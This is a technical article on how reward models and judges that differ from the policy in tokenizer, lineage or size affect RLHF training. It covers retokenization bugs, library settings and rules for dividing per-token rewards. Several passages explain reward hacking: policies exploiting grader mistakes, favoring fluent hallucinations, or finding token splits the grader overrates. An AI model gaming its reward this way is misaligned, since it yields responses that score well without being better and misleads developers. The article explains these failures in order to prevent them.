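# Architecture and tokenizer mismatch between reward models and the policies they grade

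## How a grader scores a policy and how the two can differ

In the last stage of training a language model, developers usually have it write responses and reward the good ones. The model being trained is called the *policy*. A run can produce hundreds of thousands of responses, far more than people could read, so a second model or a program, called the *grader*, scores them instead. Some graders start from the same weights as the policy. Others come from another company, are many times larger or smaller, and split text into different units before processing it. The policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, including responses that the grader scores highly by mistake. Developers therefore need to ask how these differences affect the scores, and whether they make the grader's mistakes easier or harder to exploit.

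### The training loop

Each training step starts with a prompt, $x$. The policy writes a response, $y$, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The training software sends the prompt and response to the grader, which returns a number, the reward $r(x,y)$. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely.

The algorithm that made this loop famous is PPO (proximal policy optimization). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. PPO needs an extra model, the value function, which predicts from each point in an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. Tokens after which the outcome beats the prediction become likelier. Left alone, the policy would drift toward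 whatever odd text the grader happens to overrate, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty. Their policy maximized the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the current policy, $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the policy before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty (0.02 in their runs). The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Both probabilities come from copies of the same model, which share one set of tokens. The grader enters the formula only through $r$, so it can be almost any kind of model.

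Newer recipes often replace PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each one counts as good or bad by comparison with the rest. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the quantity that drives the update is

$$A_i = r(x,y_i)-\text{mean}_j\, r(x,y_j)$$

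GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. If a grader gives four responses 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the last response gets +0.5. A grader that scored all four half a point too high would produce the same update. Only errors that favor one response over another do harm. The Olmo team dropped the KL penalty, as many now do, and found training stable without it, though programs rather than a model scored about four fifths of the prompts for its reasoning models.

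In online DPO (direct preference optimization), the policy writes two responses and the grader only has to pick the better one. The update then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Best-of-*n* selection doesn't train the policy, so a bad grader can still choose a bad response, but the policy never adapts to that grader. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had one policy write 16 responses to each prompt, then used the response that each of 113 graders scored highest as the final answer for that grader.

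Whatever the algorithm, the grader's score is a *proxy reward*. To find out whether the policy really improved, researchers need a better measure, the *gold reward*, such as human ratings. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward through the grader's errors instead of through better responses, and *over-optimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) attributes these problems to the reward model, policy and evaluation being numerically decoupled. Developers train the reward model, optimize the policy against it, and assume that evaluation results will improve too. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy's responses no longer resemble its training data, so they collected new human comparisons before each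 round of training.

### Scores from a number and scores from text

A *reward model* is a grader trained on preference data, usually to output one number per response. Developers build it from an ordinary language model, whose last layer predicts the next token by turning an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They replace that layer with one that turns the same vector into a single number. They keep the rest of the model, including its tokenizer, its knowledge from pretraining, and its behavior from later training.

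The new layer has to learn what people like. Labelers compare two responses to a prompt, and the model fits their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that the labeler chose and $y_l$ the one rejected. Training minimizes the average of

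$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If two responses get equal scores, a labeler is predicted to be equally likely to choose either. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the labeler would choose the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. The loss is 0.31 when the response the labeler chose is one point ahead, and 1.31 when it is one point behind.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the raw scores of two reward models have no common zero. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their reward model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. Reward models are also imprecise, even when they are closely related to their policies. Theirs predicted the choices of the labelers who had trained it 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labelers agreed with one another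 (72.6%).

A *judge* keeps the original output layer and gives its verdict as text, or as the probability of a verdict token such as "yes". The Olmo team prompted Alibaba's Qwen3 32B for a quality score between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer beside the response. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B to reason about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then rank the pair. NVIDIA calls this a generative reward model because it learned from preference data, but it works as a judge. Comparing all pairs among 16 responses would take 120 calls per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with its neighbor, which takes 16. Each response appears once in first place and once in second, to offset any bias toward a position, and its reward is its average score over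 the two comparisons.

The third kind of grader is a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs test cases. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites the noise of a trained reward model as the reason for using only such checks. A program has no pretraining that could differ from the policy's, but it can score only tasks with a checkable answer. The literature often uses two error measures for graders that accept or reject responses. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and the *AUC* is the probability that it scores a random correct response higher than a random wrong one.

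### What can differ

A *tokenizer* cuts text into the numbered units, called tokens, that a model reads and writes. Two tokenizers may split the same word at different places, and token 5,000 in one has no relation to token 5,000 in the other. Meta's researchers tested outside graders on comparisons between Llama 2-Chat responses. One was the Open Assistant project's reward model, built on DeBERTa V3, a small Microsoft model with its own vocabulary. To score a response with such a grader, the software has to decode the response to text and encode it again with the grader's tokenizer, which is called *retokenization*.

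The *chat template* is the markup that formats a conversation for a model, including markers for where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Models with the same tokenizer can have different templates. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 share a tokenizer but mark turns with different strings, so software that moves a conversation from one to the other should reformat it first.

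*Lineage* is the chain of checkpoints (saved states of the weights) that a model came from, including its post-training stages. Malik and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 policy against reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in the later training by Meta and the Allen Institute. A *model family* is a broader group, made up of the models that one developer releases under one name, such as Qwen2.5 or Llama 3. An Olmo policy with a Qwen3 judge is a family mismatch. The *size ratio* is the grader's parameter count divided by the policy's. OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, which gives ratios of 4.6, 1 and 0.03.

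| Policy | Grader | Tokenizer | Pretrained model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B | GPT-3 6B reward model | same | another size of GPT-3 | 0.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward model | same | same | 1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Qwen3 32B judge | different | different | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (31.6B) | Qwen3 235B judge | different | different | 7.4 |

No row differs in the tokenizer alone, and such pairs are rare. A model's first layer holds one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, so developers choose a tokenizer before pretraining and seldom change it later. A grader with a different tokenizer therefore nearly always comes from another pretraining run, and usually from another company, with other data and other strengths. Strictly speaking, a change of size is also a change of lineage. The 6B and 175B versions of GPT-3, for example, share an architecture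 and a tokenizer but come from separate pretraining runs. Post-training is the easiest thing to vary by itself, because many developers build on the same open base model.

This makes most comparisons hard to interpret. If NVIDIA's policy does better with the Qwen3 judge than with a small reward model of its own family, the cause could be the judge's size, Qwen's pretraining data, the written reasoning, or all of these. Experimenters have also avoided the hardest case, in which the reward model and policy use different tokenizers. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer in their PPO runs, because anything else is "complicated to implement". Their 17 reward models can therefore provide evidence about the effects of lineage but not of tokenizers.

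### Why developers matched the two

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe it as standard practice to give the policy and reward model the same architecture, and often the same initial checkpoint. This is largely for convenience. A team that has just fine-tuned a chat model has one that can already process chat responses well, and only needs to replace the last layer to turn it into a reward model.

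PPO was another reason to give the reward model the same tokenizer as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value function from the reward model's weights. A value function estimates a value at each token of the policy's response, so it needs the policy's tokenizer, and so does any reward model used to initialize it. GRPO has no value function, so it removes this constraint.

Meta's researchers gave the best-known argument in principle for matching the two models. They started their reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would contain the same knowledge. They feared that an information mismatch could otherwise favor hallucinations, or invented facts. A reward model that lacks a fact cannot distinguish a true answer from a fluent invention, and if labelers tended to like confident detail, it may well score the invention higher. Training then makes such inventions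 more likely.

This is an argument rather than a measured result, and the closest numbers in *Llama 2* do not settle it. On Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, its helpfulness reward model agreed with the labelers 63.2% of the time, against 58.6% for GPT-4 and 53.8% for the Open Assistant model. But Meta had trained its reward model on comparisons of this kind, which the other two had never seen, so shared weights may explain none of its lead. The argument also leaves out a drawback. Shared knowledge helps the grader recognize what the policy got right, but the grader has no way to detect a falsehood that both models learned in pretraining.

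### Why they depart from it

InstructGPT, which influenced the standard recipe, used a 6B reward model even for its 175B policy. The first reason was compute, since a 175B reward model and a value function of the same size would have added 350 billion parameters to the run, while the 6B pair added 12 billion. The large reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them poor starting points for the value function. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models led to equally strong policies. The final reward model started from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public question-answering and inference datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and starting from the plain GPT-3 or the fine-tuned chat model gave similar results. This is mild evidence that a close match isn't necessary, though policies were much weaker then than they are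 today.

Small graders remain in use. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the shopping company Shopee trained a model in the hundred-billion-parameter class with a judge built on an 8B Qwen3 model that had learned from DeepSeek's outputs. The judge returns 1 if a response is at least as good as a reference answer and 0 if it is worse. Shopee's team trained and froze the judge before training the policy.

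Availability, by contrast, favors graders larger than the policy. Anyone can download a strong open model and prompt it to grade without collecting preference data, as the Olmo team in effect did with Qwen3 32B for policies of 7B and 32B. NVIDIA chose its 235B judge for quality. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier findings that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones and so lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same judge and nearly the same recipe. Malik and colleagues saw PPO results drop when the reward model started from a different model than the policy, so they advise copying a good reward model's recipe rather than its checkpoint.

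Researchers wanted an independent check before any of these judges existed. Meta's researchers tracked their chat model's win rate against ChatGPT with their own reward models, but acknowledged that these might favor their own policy. They repeated the comparison using GPT-4, which had no part in the training, as the judge. The lead shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

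A grader with a different name from the policy is not necessarily independent of it, because the grader may have produced some of the policy's training data. The Qwen3 32B model that scored Olmo 3's chat responses had also written the preferred responses that the Allen Institute used to train its reasoning models one stage earlier. The model that NVIDIA turned into a judge had also already produced about 32 billion tokens of scientific questions and answers for the policy's pretraining data.

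## Passing a response between two tokenizers for a single score

When the policy and the grader have different tokenizers, each response must be retokenized for the grader, but the score needs no conversion. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained policies from different model families side by side and let them exchange responses and rewards. The responses had to be passed as text, while the rewards were passed unchanged. With one score per response, nearly all possible errors arise in passing the response to the grader.

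### From the policy's tokens to the grader's

Suppose a user asks a Qwen2.5 policy "What's 2+2?" and it answers "4." Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article about a common bug in training code, shows this answer as three token IDs: 19 for the digit, 13 for the period and 151645 for the special token that ends the turn.

The most basic mistake is to pass this list to a grader with a different vocabulary. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so a Llama 3 grader has no entry for 151645, and the program stops with an error. The reverse case is worse because it causes no error. Qwen2.5's vocabulary is larger, so every number from a Llama 3 policy is valid for a Qwen2.5 grader. Most words turn into other words, and the grader scores the resulting gibberish. In the training log, this looks like a reward that doesn't rise, or that moves without any visible change in the responses. Developers can catch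 the mistake before the run by sending a few obviously good and obviously bad responses through the whole pipeline and checking that the good ones score higher.

Decoding to text avoids this, but the software has to handle special tokens, which mark structure such as the start of a text, the end of a turn, or the padding that brings all responses in a batch to the same length. Decoders can leave these tokens out, and they should when the grader uses a different tokenizer. Otherwise, that tokenizer will process a leftover end marker as ordinary brackets and letters at the end of the answer.

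Leftover padding does more harm than a stray end-of-text marker. Hugging Face's documentation page *PPO Trainer* shows logged responses that end with an end-of-text marker and a row of padding markers. Its example commands build the policy and the reward model on the same Pythia model, so both have the same markers. If those strings went to a grader with another tokenizer, the padding would count as content. A stray end marker on every response might not matter much, since GRPO subtracts any score shift shared by the whole group. But short responses get more padding than long ones, so leftover padding would make the score depend on length. Stripping the grader's own markers doesn't help, because the policy's markers are different strings.

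Dropping special tokens can also remove useful information. If the markers around a policy's reasoning are special tokens, decoding deletes them but keeps the reasoning, so the grader receives a long train of thought with nothing separating it from the answer.

The software then places the prompt and response in the grader's chat template. One easy error is to keep the policy's template, whose markers again arrive as plain text. Another is to write special tokens twice, because many tokenizers add a start-of-text token automatically and many templates already contain one. The GRPO code in Hugging Face's TRL library, *grpo_trainer.py*, prevents this duplication by turning off the tokenizer's automatic tokens. However, it also turns them off when a dataset holds plain text instead of conversations. No template supplies the start token in that case, so a reward model that always received one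 in training now receives the text without it.

Templates also add their own text. Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system prompt if the conversation has none, and Qwen3's puts an empty reasoning block before the last answer. Neither is an error if the reward model was trained with the same template. The reward model should get the format it was trained on, even if it looks odd.

The template adds an end marker to the assistant's turn even if the policy never produced one. If the policy ran into its length limit (256 tokens by default in TRL's GRPO trainer), the grader receives a response that stops in mid-sentence but ends with a normal marker. The grader may well score it low, but only the policy's token list shows for certain that the response was unfinished, so truncation should be handled on the policy's side. For PPO, Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the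 score of any response without an end token, and uses a penalty of 1.0 in its examples. For GRPO, TRL logs the share of unfinished responses and can mask them during training, though masking is off by default.

Next, the grader's tokenizer encodes the text and adds its own padding. A reward model can calculate an output at every position, and the software uses the one at the last token that isn't padding. It finds that token by looking for the padding number, so the reward model's setting has to match its tokenizer's, a requirement noted in a comment in TRL's code. With the wrong number, the score may come from a padding position, and the same response can then score differently depending on what else is in its batch. Scoring a response once alone and once beside a much longer one will expose the fault. A subtler error can occur if the grader has no padding token, because TRL then uses the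 end-of-text token instead. The search can skip the real end token and take the score one position early, which is harmless only if the reward model's training did the same.

Length limits also cause problems, because they are set in tokens and the two tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In the *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, another open-source library, an example reward server has a limit of 8,192 tokens. If the policy has the same limit and the grader's tokenizer needs 10% more tokens for the same text, the longest conversations come to about 9,010 tokens. Cutting them at the end would remove about the last 820 tokens, which usually include the final answer. Long responses would then score low even when they were good, and training would push the policy to write shorter ones. Cutting from the start would remove the question instead.

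PPO normally adds the score to the last token of the policy's response, so that token's position must come from the policy's token list. If the policy's response has three tokens but the grader's tokenizer splits it into five, position five in the policy's list holds padding or doesn't exist, and a reward placed there is lost. GRPO doesn't need the position because it gives every token in the response the same advantage. Graders that score individual tokens are much harder to support because they need a full alignment between the two lists.

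### What the libraries do

How much of this a developer has to handle depends on the library, and in TRL also on the algorithm. TRL's GRPO trainer does the whole conversion in about a dozen lines. It loads the grader's own tokenizer unless the user supplies one, formats the conversation with the grader's template, and encodes the result. It sets no length limit at this step, so the user has to ensure long responses fit the grader. TRL's PPO trainer accepts only one tokenizer, so using it unmodified requires a reward model with the policy's vocabulary.

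According to the verl library's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, one setting names the tokenizer that decodes the policy's responses. When it is set, verl decodes each response to plain text, applies the reward model's chat template and then scores the result. The documentation allows users to switch this off if the two chat templates are identical, but doing so is safe only if the vocabularies are identical too. Several developers have given their models the same template as Qwen but a different vocabulary. If one of these models is paired with a Qwen model, switching off the conversion would send the policy's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary.

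A second verl setting keeps the prompt's original tokens, without the policy's template, so that the software can decode them for the grader. It is off by default. According to one line of the page, developers should turn it on when the tokenizers differ; according to another, when the templates differ. A developer with a mismatched grader should check both settings, because only one of them enables conversion by default.

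OpenRLHF's custom reward functions receive the prompt and response as strings, and a large reward model can run on a separate server. This prevents token numbers from being mixed up, but whoever writes the function still has to make sure the text is in the grader's format. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes a similar separation, in which the library runs the reward model as an "environment" with its own tokenizer setting. In the example, that setting points to the reward model's own files.

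### One text, several token sequences

Decoding permanently discards how the policy split the text into tokens. A tokenizer normally encodes a given string the same way every time, but a policy generates one token at a time and can produce the same string from a different sequence of tokens.

Suppose a policy's vocabulary contains "un", "happiness" and "unhappiness", and, for simplicity, that it can write "unhappiness" only as the single token or as "un" followed by "happiness". At some point in a response, the policy writes the single token with probability 0.06. It writes "un" with probability 0.10 and then "happiness" with probability 0.20, so the two-token version has a probability of 0.02. Both versions decode to the same text, so a grader that receives text gives them the same score, say 1.5. For the policy, they are separate events with log-probabilities of −2.81 and −3.91. An update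 that rewards the two-token version makes "un" more likely, and "happiness" more likely after "un", but doesn't reinforce the single token.

The KL penalty differs too. Suppose that before training the single token also had a probability of 0.06, but the two-token version had only 0.001. The log-ratios in the penalty are then

$$\log\frac{0.06}{0.06}=0,\qquad \log\frac{0.02}{0.001}\approx 3.0$$

With InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, the penalized reward is 1.50 for the single token and 1.44 for the pair. The general relation follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. If $t$ is a token sequence and $s$ is the text it decodes to, then

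$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(t)\,\|\,\pi_0(t)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(t\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(t\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The first term on the right measures the change in what the policy writes, and the second measures the change in how it splits the same text into tokens. The second term is never negative, so the divergence between token sequences is at least as large as the divergence between texts. In the example, the word adds 0.060 to the total, of which 0.022 comes from the policy writing the word more often and 0.038 from splitting it differently.

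The grader receives neither the policy's token split nor its probabilities, so its score doesn't show whether the policy is fluent or has begun to assemble words out of unusual pieces. The KL penalty slightly discourages this drift, but Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's GRPO code, lists its default as zero. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't hold the splits in place, though it also doesn't push them in a particular direction as long as the reward depends on the text alone.

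Rewards that count tokens are an exception. The same documentation gives two sample functions that reward longer responses, one by counting tokens and the other by counting characters. The text " in the sky." earns 4 points from the first and 12 from the second. A policy could raise the first score by splitting the same text into smaller tokens, which would leave the second score unchanged.

Retokenization may make a grader slightly harder to exploit. If the policy and the reward model share a vocabulary and the software passes token IDs directly, any unusual split of the text into tokens reaches the reward model intact. Reward models are usually trained on text tokenized in the standard way, so they rarely see such splits in training, and a policy might find one that they score too highly. Retokenizing the text prevents this by replacing the unusual split with the standard one, whether or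 not the two tokenizers differ. This argument is based on how the software works and is not evidence of how often policies would find such splits.

### When re-encoded tokens return to the policy

Retokenization damages training when the new tokens are used to update the policy. In the May 2026 article, Hugging Face describes how this happens to policies that call tools, such as a calculator, in the middle of a response. The software has to decode the policy's tokens to check for a tool call. A natural implementation then adds the tool's result to the conversation and encodes everything again. But if the policy wrote "hello" as "he" and "llo", the new list may contain the single token "hello", and the update then adjusts the probability of a token that the policy never chose.

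Reading a tool call and writing it out again at the same point can also change the spacing, reorder the arguments, or turn "false" into "False". The symptoms described in the article are occasional unexplained jumps in the loss and, eventually, an error because two lists have different shapes. The program keeps running until that error, so a developer may train for some time on a faulty signal.

All of this can happen with the policy's tokenizer alone. Hugging Face's solution keeps the sampled tokens in one list, never encodes them again, and uses the decoded text only to decide which tool to call. The software still has to encode the tool's reply. To get the right tokens, it formats a dummy conversation with and without a reply and takes the difference. This works only if adding a reply leaves all the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true for 18 of the 19 model families Hugging Face checked.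 Qwen3 failed because its template drops the empty reasoning block once another message follows, and a one-line change to the template fixed it. TRL's code now uses the same method and stops with an error if the earlier tokens have changed.

The article establishes the mechanism but gives no figures for how often a split changes or how much this harms a run. Giving the grader a re-encoded copy doesn't break the rule against re-encoding, because the update still uses the original tokens. TRL's GRPO code keeps the two separate by passing the copy to the reward model and using only the returned score.

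### Missing experiments

Malik and colleagues left reward models with a different tokenizer from the policy's out of their PPO runs because they were difficult to support. The difficulty is real for a program built around one list of token IDs. A developer would have to add decoding, a second template and a second padding rule, and initialize the value function differently. For GRPO with a single score per response, TRL now supplies the necessary code.

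Their decision excluded some of the strongest graders from the training experiments. Six of the top 21 models on their benchmark are reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 or Alibaba's Qwen3, and none of them could be used. The decision also excluded the team's own reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which beat even its 70B Llama 3.1 reward models on math. The best-of-16 test could include them, but it involves no training, so it can't show whether a Qwen grader would keep its advantage in math as a policy adapted to its mistakes.

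A cleaner experiment on tokenization would use a policy and a reward model with the same vocabulary and train twice, once passing token IDs directly and once decoding them to text and re-encoding it. The reward model would be the same in both runs, so any consistent difference would come from the conversion. That difference would probably be small, because a grader that receives correctly formatted text processes it in the same units as in its training, whatever units the policy used to write it.

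## Assigning rewards to single tokens when vocabularies differ

A single score for a whole response doesn't show which words made it good or bad. Developers can get finer rewards from the probabilities a language model calculates for every token it reads, or by training a reward model to score each sentence. But these scores apply to the grader's tokens, while the update needs a reward for each of the policy's tokens. If the tokenizers differ, developers need a rule for dividing the scores among the policy's tokens.

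A single score for a whole response avoids this problem, because the response starts and ends at the same place for every tokenizer. Within the response, tokenizers often split the text differently. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, found that only 19.3% of the tokens in Qwen3 8B's vocabulary had a counterpart with the same text in Mistral 7B's, against 72.3% in Llama 3.1 8B's. Even when two vocabularies share a token, such as "happy", their tokenizers can still split "unhappy" differently. Even with the same tokenizer on both sides, decoding and re-encoding left 3.6% of response tokens without a one-to-one match, which Yang and colleagues attribute to text normalization and special tokens.

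### Dividing a score by characters

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use the grader's log-probabilities themselves as the reward. They assume that a capable model assigns higher probability to good responses than to bad ones, so their method needs no preference data. To move the log-probabilities onto the policy's tokens, the software decodes both token lists to the same string and records which characters each token covers. If policy token $t$ covers the characters from $a_t$ up to but not including $b_t$, its reward is

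$$r_t=\sum_s w_{t,s}\,\log \pi_g(v_s\mid x,v_{<s}),\qquad w_{t,s}=\frac{|\mathrm{span}(v_s)\cap[a_t,b_t)|}{|\mathrm{span}(v_s)|}$$

Here $v_s$ is the grader's $s$-th token, and $\pi_g$ is the probability the grader assigns to it given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens. The weight $w_{t,s}$ is the share of that token's characters that lie inside policy token $t$.

Suppose the policy writes "unhappiness" as the tokens "un" and "happiness", while the grader's tokenizer splits it into "unh", "appi" and "ness", with log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.6 and −0.3. Two of the three letters in "unh" are in "un", so "un" gets two thirds of −1.2, or −0.8. "Happiness" gets the remaining −0.4 plus the other two values, for a total of −1.3. The two rewards add up to −2.1, the grader's total.

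An alternative is to give each policy token the average score of the grader tokens that overlap it. "Un" then gets −1.2 and "happiness" gets −0.7, for a total of −1.9. The total would have been −0.7 if the policy had written the word as one token, and −2.1 if it had used the grader's three tokens. The text and the grader's probabilities are the same in all three cases, so averaging makes the reward depend on how the policy split the word.

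| Rule | "un" | "happiness" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by character overlap | −0.80 | −1.30 | −2.10 |
| Average of overlapping tokens | −1.20 | −0.70 | −1.90 |
| Even split across the word | −1.05 | −1.05 | −2.10 |

The overlap rule is exact when a policy token begins and ends where grader tokens do, because the log-probabilities of consecutive tokens add. It is approximate when a grader token straddles a policy token's boundary. The formula spreads the −1.2 for "unh" evenly over three letters, but the grader may have assigned nearly all its probability to words starting with "un" and very little to an "h" after it. An exact value for "un" would require summing the probabilities of every continuation starting with those letters. The reward for "un" also depends on the "h", which the policy had not yet generated when it generated "un".

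Even the rule about totals has an exception for whitespace. Policy tokens that contain only whitespace get a value of zero and no gradient, so any log-probability the grader assigned to a blank line, for example, is left out of the total.

Gorbett and Shirazi then apply GRPO's within-group comparison separately at each token position. This step is rougher, because the eighth tokens of two responses may have nothing to do with each other. One may also cover three grader tokens and be assigned three log-probabilities, while the other is assigned one. The authors call the per-token reward a heuristic extension of a whole-response reward, which averages the log-probabilities over the grader's own tokens (−0.7 in the example) and needs no alignment.

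A frozen Gemma model graded six small policies from four model families. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each trained policy with its starting point on 805 prompts. The trained versions won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. Part of that gain doesn't come from the grader's knowledge, since a grader with random weights still brought one Qwen policy to 55.8%, compared with 70.0% for the best real graders. Gorbett and Shirazi did not compare the overlap rule with averaging, or per-token rewards with a whole-response score. Their results therefore show that a policy can improve with rewards aligned this way, but not whether it improves more than it would with those alternatives.

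### Keeping totals within words and chunks

Liu and colleagues needed an alignment for a different purpose, to train one policy on responses that another policy wrote. The update should correct for how likely the other policy was to write each response, which requires that policy's log-probabilities on the tokens of the policy being trained. Programs checked the answers, so no reward model was involved, but the same arithmetic would work for per-token rewards.

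The software adds up the log-probabilities within each word (the text between spaces) and divides the sum evenly among the learner's tokens for that word. In the example, "un" and "happiness" get −1.05 each. The response's total is unchanged if every token belongs to a single word and every word has at least one learner token. Otherwise, the error is the sum of the log-probabilities that could not be assigned. Liu and colleagues prove that this error is at most $B\,C$, where $C$ is the number of unassigned tokens and $B$ is the largest absolute value allowed for one log-probability. The correction factor depends exponentially on the total, so losing a log-probability of −0.5 makes the factor 39% too small.

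This bound covers only totals, so it doesn't limit how badly the rule may divide credit inside a word. For a Qwen3 model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the word rule's error stayed between 0.01% and 0.03% on texts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, while copying values from position to position gave errors of about 100%. On Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, where one stretch without spaces can be a whole sentence, the word rule's error exceeded 120%, but treating each character as a word brought it below 1%. The error also compares only totals for each word or character, so it would be close to zero even if the credit inside every word went to the wrong token.

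A Qwen2.5-Math policy trained on a partner's responses reached 69% on a math benchmark with the correction and 58% without it. The run without it didn't use the partner's probabilities at all, so the 11-point gap measures the benefit of having any correction, not the benefit of an even split. A test without training comes closer to measuring the effect of bad alignment. When the researchers deliberately scrambled the map from tokens to words, the share of responses with at least one correction factor above 10 rose from 10% to 99% for a pair of Qwen models, and from 20% to 99% for Qwen and Phi. Such a factor would multiply a token's influence on the update by more than 10 if the algorithm didn't clip it.

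Yang and colleagues tested how credit is divided. They used *on-policy distillation*, in which the policy writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, assigns to them, so the teacher acts as a per-token grader. To align the two token lists, the software starts with one token from each and keeps extending the shorter side until both decode to the same text. The tokens "un" and "unh" don't match, and the two sides match only at the end of the word, so the whole word becomes one chunk. Each policy token in it first gets an equal part of the teacher's total, again −1.05.

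The software then regroups the policy's tokens into blocks of up to six. The credit for block $g$ is the gap between the teacher's log-probabilities, $\tilde\ell^T_i$, and the policy's own, $\ell^S_i$, and each token gets a share of it:

$$A_g=\sum_{i\in g}\big(\tilde\ell^T_i-\ell^S_i\big),\qquad \hat A_i=w_iA_g,\qquad \sum_{i\in g}w_i=1$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger where the policy was uncertain about the next token, and smaller where the teacher's scores jump between neighboring tokens. In the earlier KL example, the policy wrote "un" and "happiness" with log-probabilities that added up to −3.91. If the two tokens form a block, its credit is −2.1 + 3.91, or 1.81. An even split would give each token about 0.9. If the policy's entropy (a measure of its uncertainty) was 2.0 at "un" and 0.5 at "happiness", CAST gives them 1.45 and 0.36. The block's total is exact by construction, but the weights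 are a rule of thumb about where a correction will be useful. Yang and colleagues point out that smooth teacher scores are not evidence that the teacher is right.

With this rule, a Mistral 7B policy distilled from a Qwen3 8B teacher averaged 47.22 on six math, science and code benchmarks, against 45.07 with an even split. When the researchers shuffled the same weights among the tokens of each block, the average fell to 44.17, slightly below the 44.33 the policy scored before distillation. So misplacing credit by a few tokens at most was enough to cancel the benefit of the teacher. Over three training seeds, CAST averaged 47.01 and the even split 44.81. Each of those figures comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods, but the difference between them is several times the variation between seeds.

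Tokenizer mismatch explains little of this gain. When a Qwen3 1.7B policy learned from the same teacher, with the same tokenizer on both sides, CAST beat the even split by 2.26 points and the shuffled weights by 3.20. With Mistral, the differences were 2.15 and 3.05. The text has to be aligned when tokenizers differ, but deciding which token in a phrase deserves the credit is just as important when the tokenizers match.

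Some policy tokens get no credit because the software discards matches that are too long or unreliable. Their probabilities can still drift, since every token depends on the same weights, so CAST adds a KL penalty at those positions only. Removing the penalty cut Mistral's average from 47.22 to 44.00 with two responses per prompt, but only from 46.07 to 46.00 with one, so it's unclear how much the penalty matters in general.

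### Rewards at sentence ends

Rewarding whole sentences instead of single tokens avoids most of these difficulties. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li et al., 2025) uses a separate model to divide the response into sentences. The reward model scores the text up to the end of each sentence, and a sentence's reward is the change in that score since the previous sentence end, multiplied by a learned weight. The reward goes to the policy token that covers the sentence's last character in the original string.

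Rewards don't have to be divided, so their sizes are exact. A reward's position can be off by part of a token, for example when one token contains both a period and the line break after it. This does little harm because the algorithm credits each token with the sum of all rewards from its position onward, so moving a reward by one token changes the credit of only one token. Gorbett and Shirazi's method, by contrast, judges each token only by its own reward, so a token loses any part of its reward that is assigned to a neighbor.

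Qiu and colleagues get the character positions by re-encoding the response text, so one unusual token split could shift every later reward. As with PPO's single reward, the positions should come from the tokens the policy sampled.

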